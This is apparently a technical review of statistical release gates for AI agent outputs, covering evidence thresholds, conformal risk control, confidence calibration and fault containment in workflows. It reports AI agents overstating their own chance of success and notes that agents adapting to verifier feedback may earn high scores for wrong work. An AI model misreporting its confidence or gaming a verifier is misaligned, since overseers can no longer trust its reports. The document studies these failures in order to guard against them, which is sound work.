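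Writing a new program each time doesn't solve the problem if the new one makes the same mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied programs by 12 models for 224 problems. Even programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their errors were independent. When the researchers combined programs from a single model by majority vote, they got less than 30% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. If two programs share a mistake that the open tests don't cover, both get a perfect score, so the second score adds little evidence.

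### Wrong releases on feasible tasks

Even when the assumption holds, α limits releases on infeasible tasks only. To find what this means for someone who uses the output, let π be the share of tasks that are infeasible and *r* the share of feasible tasks on which the rule releases something. The share of releases that come from infeasible tasks is then at most

πα / (πα + (1 − π)*r*).

In the experiment, π was 30/178, or 0.169, and *r* was 0.77. With α at 0.10, the limit is 0.0169/(0.0169 + 0.640), or about 2.6% of releases. If half the tasks were infeasible and *r* stayed the same, the limit would be 11.5%, and if 80% were infeasible, it would be 34%. An owner who gives the agent much harder work can therefore see many more bad releases even if α stays the same.

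Wrong releases on feasible tasks add to the 2.6%. If 5% of the releases on feasible tasks were wrong, the limit on the overall failure rate would be 5% + 95% × 2.6%, or about 7.4%. The rule has no setting that controls the 5%.

One more problem from the experiment, Mbpp/643, shows how such an error can happen. It asks whether a word contains the letter "z" anywhere except at its beginning or end. The agent solved it on the first turn, lost the solution and found it again several times:

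| Turn | Open tests passed | Right? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Yes | 1.6 |
| 2 | 29 | No | 1.8 |
| 3 | 29 | No | 2.2 |
| 4 | 29 | No | 2.6 |
| 5 | 30 | Yes | 4.0 |
| 6 | 29 | No | 4.8 |
| 7 | 30 | Yes | 7.5 |
| 8 | 29 | No | 8.9 |
| 9 | 30 | Yes | 13.8 |

At α = 0.10, the rule released the program from turn 9, which was correct. But the wrong programs had also raised the evidence, and the rule releases whichever program is current when the evidence reaches the threshold. If the owner had set α at 0.125, the threshold would have been 8 and the rule would have released the wrong program from turn 8. The user needs to know whether this particular program is correct, but the evidence is about whether the agent can solve the task.

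The rule would have prevented that error if it had also required a program to pass every open test before release, even once the evidence reached the threshold. This condition would also have blocked all ten programs for the pattern problem at any α. It only removes releases, so it can't weaken the limit on infeasible tasks. But it depends on the tests being valid, and a test that wrongly rejects good work would block release altogether.

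The owner should also save each program that passes every test, because an agent that keeps revising may break a correct program. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) made a small model revise its repairs to 30 Python functions three times, including repairs that were already correct. When the model received current test results, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision but only 67.3% after the second, although 84.7% of runs had produced a correct program at some point. A rule that waits for six good scores risks the same damage because it makes the agent continue after it has succeeded. The owner can avoid this by releasing a saved program once there is enough evidence.

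Outdated feedback makes the damage worse. Gao and colleagues gave a larger model correct programs to revise. It broke 4 of 135 when given current test results, but 34 of 135 when given a report of failures from an earlier, incorrect version. They recommend tying each test result to the exact version of the code that produced it and keeping the last verified version. In a separate trial, these safeguards prevented all observed damage to correct programs, but the agent also repaired fewer incorrect ones.

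Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a formula for when another revision is worthwhile. If a revision fixes a share *f* of wrong candidates and breaks a share *b* of right ones, it improves a candidate's chance of being right only if that chance is below *f*/(*f* + *b*). With *f* at 40% and *b* at 10%, the owner should stop revising once the candidate is at least 80% likely to be right. In a deliberately difficult test on school mathematics problems, the percentage of answers that ended up right was 60.6 points higher with their stopping method than with always making five repairs.

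### When right and wrong runs look alike

No release rule can separate feasible tasks from infeasible ones if the records of their runs look the same. Cho and Sun prove a limit that applies to every rule, not just theirs. Let *d* be the total variation distance between feasible and infeasible runs. This is the largest possible difference between the two groups in the probability of any event in the record, such as "at least six perfect scores". For any rule that uses only that record,

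release rate on feasible tasks ≤ release rate on infeasible tasks + *d*.

If the two kinds of run are indistinguishable, *d* is 0. A rule that releases on at most 10% of infeasible tasks can then release on at most 10% of feasible ones. A rule with the same limit can release on 77% of feasible tasks only if *d* is at least 0.67.

A better formula can't make up for a weak verifier, because a wrong program that always passes the open tests produces the same series of perfect scores as a correct one. A rule that uses only the scores must release both or neither, so the owner needs new information to tell them apart.

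### Getting new evidence on each turn

A fresh set of tests on each turn is one source of new information. The table compares the chance that an unchanged wrong program gets six perfect scores with the same tests every turn and with fresh tests every turn. It assumes that each test is drawn at random from the inputs the program will receive in use.

| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Same 30 tests six times | Six different sets of 30 |
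|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 16% |
| 2% | 55% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 4.2% | Practically zero |

Repeating the same tests adds nothing after the first run, whereas using new tests each time means the program has to pass 180 different ones. New tests are therefore very likely to catch a program that is wrong on one input in 20, but less likely to catch one that is wrong on one in 100. The rule also needs the condition that a program must never have failed a valid test. Without it, a score of 29 out of 30 would count in the program's favour on every turn, even though each such score had exposed a mistake.

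If the agent hasn't changed its program, the owner can run all 180 tests at once instead of waiting another turn to run the new ones. Fresh tests also help when the agent changes its program, because it can't learn from the feedback which inputs the next set will contain.

The difficulty is finding enough good tests. Language models can write them. *ATGen* (2025) trains a test writer against a model that keeps producing programs whose bugs are harder to catch, and reports that the resulting tests are better for choosing among several candidates. In *Code-A1* (2026), the test writer reads each program and looks for its likely weaknesses. But each new test also needs a correct answer. *Code-A1* gets the answers from a known correct solution, which is available in training but usually not on a new task. Some checks don't need one, such as confirming that a sorted list is in order and has the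 same contents as the original. An owner who adopts new tests also has to use them to score the programs in the reference pool, or the ranks won't be comparable.

Another remedy is to count a repeated program only once, so that resubmitting it doesn't change the evidence. Exact copies are easy to catch, but near-copies, which were common in Verma's experiments, are harder. Comparing what the programs do on a large set of inputs will catch more near-copies than comparing their text, and doesn't require knowing the right answers.

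The owner can set the threshold from complete past runs instead of using 1/α. They record the highest evidence reached in each past run on an infeasible task, then choose a threshold that few of those runs exceeded. If wrong programs often repeat with perfect scores, the past runs will include such cases and the threshold will be higher.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) use this method in *E-valuator* for the opposite purpose, to stop runs that are likely to fail while limiting how often they stop runs that would have succeeded. They had to estimate their multipliers from data, so Ville's inequality no longer guaranteed that limit. With the limit set at 40% on one set of questions, a variant of the 1/α threshold stopped 41% of the runs that would have succeeded, and the threshold based on past runs stopped 31%.

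A more thorough remedy is to stop multiplying scores from the same run. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) instead compares each new candidate with wrong candidates from the same turn of past runs. Suppose there are 99 of those. A statistical model gives each of the 100 candidates a weight, which is higher when the candidate's recent scores look more like those of right candidates. The evidence for the new candidate is 100 times its share of the total weight, so a fifth of the weight gives evidence of 20. If the new candidate is wrong, it is one of 100 similar candidates, so its share averages 1/100 and its evidence averages 1.

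The method divides α among the turns and keeps each turn's evidence separate, never multiplying it across turns. With ten turns and α at 0.10, each turn gets 0.01, so a candidate needs evidence of 100 to qualify alone. Several candidates can qualify together with less, such as two with 50 each or five with 20 each. In the example with 99 past failures, a candidate would need all the weight to qualify alone. Because these thresholds are strict, Hegazy and colleagues use a second group of past runs with known outcomes to work out how far they can safely lower them.

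This guarantee holds however the turns of a run depend on one another, even if they repeat exactly. It also counts wrong releases on feasible tasks, which Cho and Sun's limit leaves out. But it requires new runs to resemble the past ones, so an owner who changes the model, the verifier or the type of task has to collect new runs.

Hegazy and colleagues simulated a 50-turn search in which the verifier gradually began to reward a wrong answer. With α at 0.10, about 8% of runs ended in a wrong release. They also tried the method on protein design, with 300 runs for each of two design models. They used a fast program that predicts protein structure as the verifier and a slower one, AlphaFold 3, as the oracle. When they raised α, the method returned more designs and more of them were wrong. The error rate was nearly the same whether the search stopped after one, five or ten accepted designs.

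For a search that releases one candidate, their α limits the share of all runs that end in a wrong release, counting abstentions as harmless. The failure rate among releases can be higher. If the method releases something on half of all tasks and α is 0.10, up to 20% of the released candidates can be wrong. An owner who wants to cap that rate at 10% with the same coverage has to set α to 0.05.

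## Choosing a cut-off from past runs with known outcomes

Cho and Sun's rule compares each new score with a pool of past failures. An owner who has kept both successful and failed runs can also see how often runs with each score succeeded, and choose a cut-off from that. Any number that tends to be higher for correct candidates can serve as the score. The easiest to obtain is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success.

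### The agent's own confidence

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would solve each of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The estimating agent could read the project's files but couldn't run the tests. It gave one estimate before the work began and another after seeing the finished patch. In a separate version, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

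| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after the work | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate is too high. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of this benchmark's tasks are broken, so the tests may have failed some correct patches. But even if they had wrongly failed 30 out of 100 patches, each model's estimate after the work would still have been too high.

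The models also erred more toward overconfidence. On failed tasks, 62% of all estimates were 70% or higher, while on successful tasks only 11% were below 30%. Agreement between models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

### Ranking tasks and stating probabilities

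A confidence score can be far from the true probability of success and still separate right results from wrong ones. Suppose an agent solves 30% of its tasks, and reports 90% confidence on every task it solves and 80% on every task it fails. Its average estimate of 83% is far too high, but a cut-off of 85% accepts all the right results and rejects all the wrong ones. If another agent also solves 30% of its tasks but reports 30% confidence on every task, its estimates match its success rate exactly, but no cut-off can separate its right results from its wrong ones.

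Researchers measure these two qualities separately:

- AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well the scores work as probabilities. It groups runs with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps. Zero is perfect.

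The agent that reports 90% or 80% has an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of 0.59. The one that always reports 30% has an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of 0. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports a real case close to the second, using a confidence score based on the probabilities a model assigned to its own words. For one small model on Python tasks, the recalibrated score was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.002, but almost useless for choosing what to release, with an AUROC of 0.52.

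In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards. The AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance, but the earlier estimates did better for all three models, even though the agent had less information then. The agent may become overconfident after seeing a plausible patch. On one task, it gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure of the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

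Looking for bugs gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the three kinds of estimate, reducing it from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23. For GPT, it lowered the estimates almost equally on right patches (11 points) and wrong ones (12 points), so it didn't improve how well they ranked right patches above wrong ones. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered the estimates more on wrong patches, which may be a real improvement in ranking, but the sample was too small to confirm it. Fitting a curve that converts reported confidence into the success rate observed on past tasks gave GPT a much lower ECE of 0.01.

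This kind of rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking. GPT's ordinary estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, so most of its rescaled estimates would probably be close to its overall success rate of 35%. With a cut-off of 1/6 for the chance of error, a candidate needs at least an 83% chance of being right, so the owner would release almost nothing. That is the right decision if this score is the only evidence, but the owner needs a score that better separates right candidates from wrong ones to get any use from the agent.

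*Beyond Confidence* (2026) also finds that, for code models generally, a signal can be "useful for ranking" but "unsafe as a probability". No measure it tested was reliable across all tasks and models, so it recommends checking each measure on the task and model it will be used for.

### Better scores from inside the model and from training

Mammen and colleagues obtained better rankings by training a simple statistical model to predict success from a language model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while working. For a 14-billion-parameter coding model, AUROC rose from 0.63 with the word-probability score to 0.81 with this approach on command-line tasks, and from 0.62 to 0.84 on database queries. The better of their two methods varied by task and model. The approach needs labelled past runs and access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't usually offer.

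Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained an agent to report better confidence. The agent, built on a model with seven billion parameters, played ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. At every step it wrote its next action and the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. During training it made six attempts at each task, and the final outcome of an attempt served as the label for every step in it. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for confidence was

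1 − (*c* − *Y*)<sup>2</sup>.

On average, this reward is highest when the agent states the true probability. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, stating 20% gives an average reward of 0.84, while stating 90% gives 0.35.

Hathidara tried four versions of the training. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of that drop came from the agent learning to give lower confidence overall. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. There is more modest evidence that the agent also got better at ranking steps. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still solved only about 20% of its tasks.

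Most of the improvement was in predicting which tasks the agent would fail. When the agent made several attempts at one task, training didn't detectably help it recognise the good ones, although there was some early improvement in a second text game. A score like this can help an owner decide which tasks to give to a person, but may not help them choose among five attempts at the same task.

Low confidence can also mean that the request was unclear. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report their doubt about the action and about the request as separate numbers. In half of the tasks, a necessary detail was deliberately left out. Across five models, agents that reported two numbers were better at deciding when to ask the user a question than agents that reported one. When the doubt is about the request, asking the user may lead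 to a usable result where the agent would otherwise have abstained.

### Coverage and error at each cut-off

Once the owner has a score that ranks candidates reasonably well, selective prediction provides a simple way to choose a cut-off:

1. Collect past runs, with the score and the oracle's label for each.
2. Sort them by score.
3. For each possible cut-off, work out what share of the runs would have been released (the coverage) and what share of those were wrong.
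4. Compare the results at different cut-offs.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractRL*, did this for a system that repairs faulty tool calls, the structured instructions an agent sends to other software. A call might lack a required field or have a number where a date belongs. The system proposes a small correction with a confidence score, or abstains. The researchers labelled each correction by running the repaired call in a test environment and checking the result. They set four cut-offs in advance. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, using the earlier penalties of 150 units for the harm of a wrong release and 30 for a missing result.

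| Cut-off | Coverage | Failure rate among releases | Failure rate among the extra cases released compared with the next higher cut-off | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40.5% | 1.7% | – | 19.1 |
| 0.80 | 66.9% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 13.5 |
| 0.70 | 81.6% | 4.6% | 11.8% | 12.2 |
| 0.50 | 94.8% | 7.2% | 23.4% | 13.8 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.90 reduces the failure rate from 7.2% to 1.7%, but it also reduces coverage from 95% to 40%. The best choice depends on the failure rate within each range of scores, shown in the fourth column. Cases with scores between 0.50 and 0.70 are wrong 23.4% of the time. This is above the break-even failure rate of 16.7%, at which releasing a result and withholding it do equal expected harm. The owner should therefore withhold these cases, even though the overall failure rate at 0.50 is only 7.2%, so 0.70 does the least harm of the four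 cut-offs. If a wrong release does 20 times as much harm as a missing result, the break-even rate is 4.8%, and cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.90 are almost equally good.

The trade-off is this favourable because the score separates good calls from bad ones well, with an AUROC above 0.9. With an AUROC near 0.5, a higher cut-off would reduce coverage and leave the failure rate about the same. The task is also narrow, since the researchers damaged working calls in known ways.

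### How many past runs are enough

A failure rate from a few dozen runs can be misleading. Suppose 60 past runs score above the cut-off and two of them are wrong. The observed failure rate is 3.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the owner needs at least 59 runs above the cut-off with no errors, and to show that it is below 1%, at least 299.

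A cautious owner can choose the lowest cut-off at which this upper limit, not the observed rate, meets the target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses such limits to set cut-offs for answering multiple-choice questions. However, an owner who tries a hundred cut-offs and keeps the best is likely to pick one that did well partly by luck. Checking the chosen cut-off on fresh runs avoids this problem.

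Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, account for the search for a cut-off in their calculation. Their method uses separate data to train the score, list the possible cut-offs and make the final check. It limits the failure rate among released results and guarantees a minimum coverage, so a rule can't meet its error limit by releasing almost nothing. It also gives a lower bound on the value of the released results after subtracting a penalty for abstaining. If no cut-off meets the requirements, the method reports that. The tests were on image recognition, so how much data the method would need for agents is an open question.

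### E-valuator and the highest evidence in each run

E-valuator, introduced earlier as a way to stop runs that are likely to fail, sets its cut-off from the highest evidence in each past run. Sadhuka and colleagues apply it to verifiers that give a score after every step:

1. Split the labelled past runs into two halves.
2. In one half, fit a statistical model for each step that estimates the chance of success from the scores so far. Divide the estimated odds of failure by the overall odds of failure to get the evidence against the run.
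3. In the other half, take only the successful runs and record the highest evidence that each one reached at any step.
4. Sort these peaks and choose one near the top as the cut-off.
5. Stop a new run if its evidence ever exceeds the cut-off.

For example, suppose 60% of runs succeed overall, but after three steps the scores suggest a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure have risen from 0.67 (40 to 60) to 4 (80 to 20). The evidence is 4/0.67 = 6, so these scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

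The method works for runs of any length because it uses only one number from each past run, its peak. A run stays below the cut-off at every step if and only if its peak is below the cut-off. The limit holds even if the estimates in step 2 are inaccurate, but the method then catches fewer failures.

The owner chooses α, the largest acceptable share of successful runs to stop, and δ (delta), the acceptable chance that the past runs were unrepresentative and the true share is above α. The number of successful runs used to set the cut-off must be at least

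log δ / log(1 − α).

With both at 0.05, this gives 58.4, so the owner needs 59 successful runs, and the cut-off is the highest of their peaks. If more than 5% of good runs would exceed the cut-off, the chance that 59 in a row stayed at or below it is less than 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%. With fewer than 59 runs, the method never stops a run. With 200, it can use the fifth-highest peak, which catches more failures. Fitting the model takes additional runs, but Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled runs in total were enough.

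They tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). It kept the share of stopped successful runs within the limit on all six. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, the results were:

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, with no adjustment | 60% | 84% |
| Cut-off from past peaks, using the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |
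| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Stopping early also saved computing. On MATH, the agent produced 16% less text, but its accuracy fell noticeably, to 86% of the original.

Calibrating the verifier wouldn't provide the same limit on how many good runs a rule stops. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example with perfectly calibrated scores, restated here for 100,000 runs. The verifier gives 99,000 of them a 0.5% chance of success, and 495 of those succeed. It gives the other 1,000 a 50% chance, and 500 succeed. An owner who stops every run with a chance below 1% loses 495 of the 995 successes, or about half, rather than the 1% they might expect. The cost cut-off does require calibrated scores.

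### Turning E-valuator into a release gate

E-valuator limits how many successful runs it stops by mistake, but not how many failed runs get through. In the HotpotQA test, 22% of the failed runs still reached the end. An owner deciding what to release usually needs a limit on failed runs instead, and Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses provides one. The evidence then measures how strongly the scores point to success, and the cut-off comes from the highest evidence value in each past failed run. The owner releases a candidate only if its evidence exceeds that cut-off. With α and δ at 0.05, this requires 59 past failed runs.

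If the agent produces only one candidate, at the end of the run, the owner can use the final evidence of each failed run instead of its peak. The cut-off will be the same or lower, so more good work may be accepted.

A limit on false passes, including the swapped version's, doesn't cap the failure rate among released outputs. That rate still rises if fewer of the agent's runs succeed.

### Conformal risk control

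Conformal risk control limits an average loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any loss that has a maximum and never increases as a rule becomes stricter. For a release gate, the loss can be 1 for a wrong release and 0 for everything else, including an abstention. With *n* labelled past cases, the owner chooses the lowest cut-off for which

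(wrong releases + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is a wrong release. With 199 past cases and α at 0.05, the owner can use the lowest cut-off that would have produced no more than nine wrong releases. At that α, the owner needs at least 19 past cases, because with fewer the added 1 alone exceeds the limit.

The method limits the chance that a new task ends in a wrong release, averaged over all tasks and all the sets of past cases the owner might have collected. Most owners want to limit the failure rate among releases, but this can be higher than α because the method, like Hegazy and colleagues', counts abstentions as harmless. They also want the limit to hold for the past cases they have, but one particular set may give a cut-off that is too lenient. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to medical images with a limit of 10%, using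 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between splits, so many splits exceeded the limit. E-valuator's δ limits the chance of getting a set of past cases that makes the cut-off too lenient.

The owner can't use the failure rate among released candidates as the loss, because a stricter cut-off can raise that rate. If a cut-off of 0.70 releases 20 candidates and one is wrong, the rate is 5%. If raising the cut-off to 0.95 leaves only five candidates, including the wrong one, the rate rises to 20%. Real scores can behave like this. In Hathidara's tests, success didn't reliably increase with confidence once confidence was already high. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can miss its target by a wide margin when a stricter rule can increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends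 the theory to such losses by requiring the procedure to be stable, which roughly means that adding or removing one past case has little effect on the result.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, first decide which cases to accept, then limit the average loss among them. If the acceptance cut-off were chosen from past cases alone, the accepted past cases would differ subtly from an accepted new one, so the exact version of their method repeats the calculation for each new case, with that case included. A faster version reuses the cut-offs and gives a high-probability guarantee instead. The second stage limits loss by offering a longer list of possible answers, which suits a diagnosis better than a payment. Yu and Liu's method fits more directly when a gate must release one candidate or none.

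### When new runs stop resembling the old ones

All of these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the past ones. Conformal methods require *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely.

A cut-off chosen from past runs can exceed its error limit when the mix of tasks changes. Salem and colleagues chose a single cut-off for questions of varying difficulty, then moderately changed the mix of question groups. The cut-off exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate cut-offs by subject and difficulty eliminated the observed violations for two of the three models on one benchmark, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models abstained on every question.

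Hu and colleagues' system for repairing tool calls failed on 5% of calls with one damaged field and on about 21% of calls with several damaged fields or an ambiguous error report. If the harder calls rose from a tenth of the work to half, the overall failure rate before any abstention would rise from 6.5% to 12.8%. A single cut-off chosen on the old mix could then let through more errors than the owner planned for.

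An agent's runs can change even when its tasks stay the same. A new model makes different mistakes, and a new prompt can change how often an answer given with 80% confidence is right. If the agent adapts to the verifier's feedback, its failures may get high scores more often. The tasks can change too, because people give harder ones to an agent they have come to trust. After any of these changes, the owner can use the old cut-off as a starting point but needs newly labelled runs to set it again.

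The table compares the methods, including two from the earlier discussion of repeated attempts. The minimum numbers are for a 5% limit and, for methods that have a confidence level, 95% confidence. A change in the model, verifier or mix of tasks can invalidate any of the guarantees, so the last column lists only other problems.

| Method | Past data needed | Error it limits | What else breaks it |
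|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own confidence | None | None | Overconfidence, poor ranking |
| Rescaled confidence | Scores and outcomes of past runs | None guaranteed, but scores become closer to true probabilities | Poor ranking, too few runs |
| Cut-off with an upper confidence limit | At least 59 runs above the cut-off, with no errors | Failure rate among releases | Trying many cut-offs without allowing for the search |
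| Yu and Liu's certificate | Separate sets for training, listing cut-offs and checking | Failure rate among releases, with a minimum coverage | Too few accepted cases, in which event it certifies nothing |
| E-valuator as published | At least 59 successful runs, plus runs to fit the model | Share of successful runs stopped | Using it as a release gate without swapping the hypotheses |
| E-valuator with hypotheses swapped | At least 59 failed runs, plus runs to fit the model | Share of failed runs released | Reading the limit as a failure rate among releases |
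| Conformal risk control | At least 19 labelled cases | Wrong releases as a share of all tasks, on average | A loss that can rise as the cut-off rises |
| Cho and Sun's evidence rule | A pool of high-scoring failures | Chance of any release on an infeasible task | A wrong program that keeps its high score |
| Hegazy and colleagues' method | Failed candidates from each turn of past runs, plus a second set of runs to relax the thresholds | Wrong releases as a share of all runs | Too few past failures for the strict thresholds |

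## Workflows that produce several connected outputs

One agent run can produce several outputs that share inputs, such as two reports calculated from the same table. A mistake in the table makes both reports wrong, but a mistake in one report's own calculations doesn't affect the other. The owner has to decide separately whether to release each output, using evidence that may apply to one or both.

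### One source and two branches

Acharya and colleagues tested release rules on a workflow of this shape. It starts from a published table that compares 28 ways of finding genetic variants in sequencing data, and it has seven steps:

- Shared source: load the table.
- Branch A: select rows, average the accuracy scores for each "padding" setting (how much DNA around each target the software examines), and write report A.
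- Branch B: select rows, rank all 28 methods, and write report B.

If the averaging step goes wrong, report A is wrong but report B is still correct. Stopping the whole run would then discard a correct report, a loss of 30 units by the earlier figure for a missing result, and prevent no harm. But releasing B whenever only A fails a check isn't safe, because the fault may be in the table they share. To tell these cases apart, the owner needs a record of what each step used.

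Shared sources also make errors occur together. Suppose the table is wrong in 5% of runs and nothing else fails. Both reports are then wrong in 5% of runs, whereas two independent 5% faults would coincide in only 0.25%. Comparing the reports wouldn't reveal the error, since both would contain the same wrong numbers.

### Containment, recomputation and the release manifest

Acharya and colleagues put the workflow inside a control program, which they call a harness. It records every version of each step's output and the earlier versions used to produce it. *Containment* means that when a required check fails, the harness blocks that version and everything calculated from it, while the other branch continues. A fault spreads only through values used in a calculation, so a check that merely inspects a faulty file doesn't spread it.

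The harness can then try to recover by rerunning a step, switching to an approved alternative method, attempting a repair, or recomputing a step and everything that depends on it. Each attempt creates a new version and leaves the old one on record. The harness allows at most three attempts per step and six repairs per run.

In one development run, the working copy of the table had the labels for 50 and 100 base pairs of padding swapped for one method. All seven steps still passed their required checks, and report A listed 50 base pairs as the best setting, with an average score of 0.284 against 0.247 for 100. When a correction to the table arrived, the harness invalidated the table and the six results built on it, then recomputed all seven. The new report A listed 100 base pairs as the best setting, with 0.269 against 0.262 for 50. Recomputing used 10.25 units, the same as the first pass.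 If only the averaging step had been faulty, the harness would have had to redo just two steps.

After that run, both versions of report A still existed, but only the new one was in the *release manifest*, the list of exact versions that people may use. A finished file isn't released until it is in the manifest. Before adding a version, the harness goes back through everything that version depends on and confirms that the files are unaltered and current, that the required checks passed, and that no problem remains open.

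Evidence can also arrive after release, and the harness then records a *retraction*. This can't undo earlier uses of the result, so Acharya and colleagues still count a retracted output as released. A retraction helps only if users check the manifest again or somebody notifies them.

How much to recompute or retract depends on how precise the records are. In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) give each step a fingerprint calculated from its definition, its inputs and the fingerprints of the steps before it. If an input changes, the fingerprints of the steps that depend on it change too, and the system reruns only those steps. In a test on a policy memo, an update to an unrelated branch left the memo unchanged in every run. Agents working in an ordinary loop rewrote the memo and often added unrelated material. The tests covered only two tasks, and both researchers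 work for the company ThruWire.

Losing a source doesn't always invalidate a conclusion. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) considers a fact that two sources support. If one source is retracted, the other may be enough by itself. The paper's method therefore stores alternative sets of evidence for each fact, each meant to be sufficient alone. This matters more for a research summary than for a calculated average, which usually has only one such set.

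### Errors that other agents have already used

A bad output is harder to contain when other agents act on it as soon as it appears. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied a smart-home service in which a planning agent supplied a schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule and used it to control a desk lamp. A separate automation agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule.

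In one set of runs, an alert flagged the schedule 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. Rejecting the schedule at that point didn't help, because the assistant already had the bad entry in memory. Another 13 faulty lamp commands followed, as many as with no response at all. Blocking every device command stopped the faulty lamp commands but also the automation agent's ten correct commands. Airlock traced which work had used the schedule and stopped only that work, which blocked every faulty lamp command and let all ten correct commands through. Shutting down the planner's whole team did equally well on both counts here, since the assistant could no longer give a correct answer anyway.

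When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the schedule was enough, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct. A fault is therefore much simpler to contain when the check happens early.

### The experiment with planted faults

Acharya and colleagues compared release rules on the genetics workflow and on a simulated epidemic. The epidemic workflow also has seven steps, with one shared model specification and two branches that assume different transmission rates. For each workflow they prepared five cases of each of six kinds:

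- a clean run
- a harmless change, such as different units
- a silent error that makes one of the two outputs wrong
- an out-of-date input
- a fault in the shared source that makes both outputs wrong
- a correction or warning that arrives late

That gives 60 cases and 120 requested outputs. Every rule ran on the same cases with the same library of checks, and a separate oracle labelled the results afterwards.

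In the table, "right results" excludes outputs that the harness later retracted. The last column, calculated from the published figures, adds the cost of running the workflow to the penalties used earlier: 180 units for each wrong release, counting the missing result as one, and 30 for each other output without a right result.

| Rule | Wrong releases | Right results (of 120) | Optional checks added | Total loss |
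|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at the first failed check | 0 | 48 | All run by default | 2,940 |
| Contain the fault, no recovery | 0 | 64 | All run by default | 2,610 |
| Fixed rules with recovery | 37 | 83 | 0 | 7,324 |
| Risk estimate from the output's own checks | 0 | 51 | 235 | 3,018 |
| Risk estimate that also uses earlier steps | 0 | 100 | 248 | 1,779 |
| Every available check | 0 | 112 | 359 | 1,750 |
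| Random checks at a similar volume | 3 | 101 | 251 | 2,326 |

The benefit of containment is clearest in the ten cases with a silent error in one branch. Containment released all ten correct sibling outputs, whereas stopping everything released two. When the shared source was at fault, neither rule released any of the 20 outputs, while the risk rule that took earlier steps into account recovered and released all 20 correctly.

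The fixed rules could recover from a fault once it was detected. They were supposed to add optional checks when a required check showed a discrepancy of at least half its tolerance, but no required check showed one that large, so they ran no optional checks. Of their 37 wrong releases, 20 came from shared faults, ten from silent errors in one branch and seven from late evidence. They correctly released all the outputs affected by out-of-date inputs, because the harness can identify an old version from its records without a further check.

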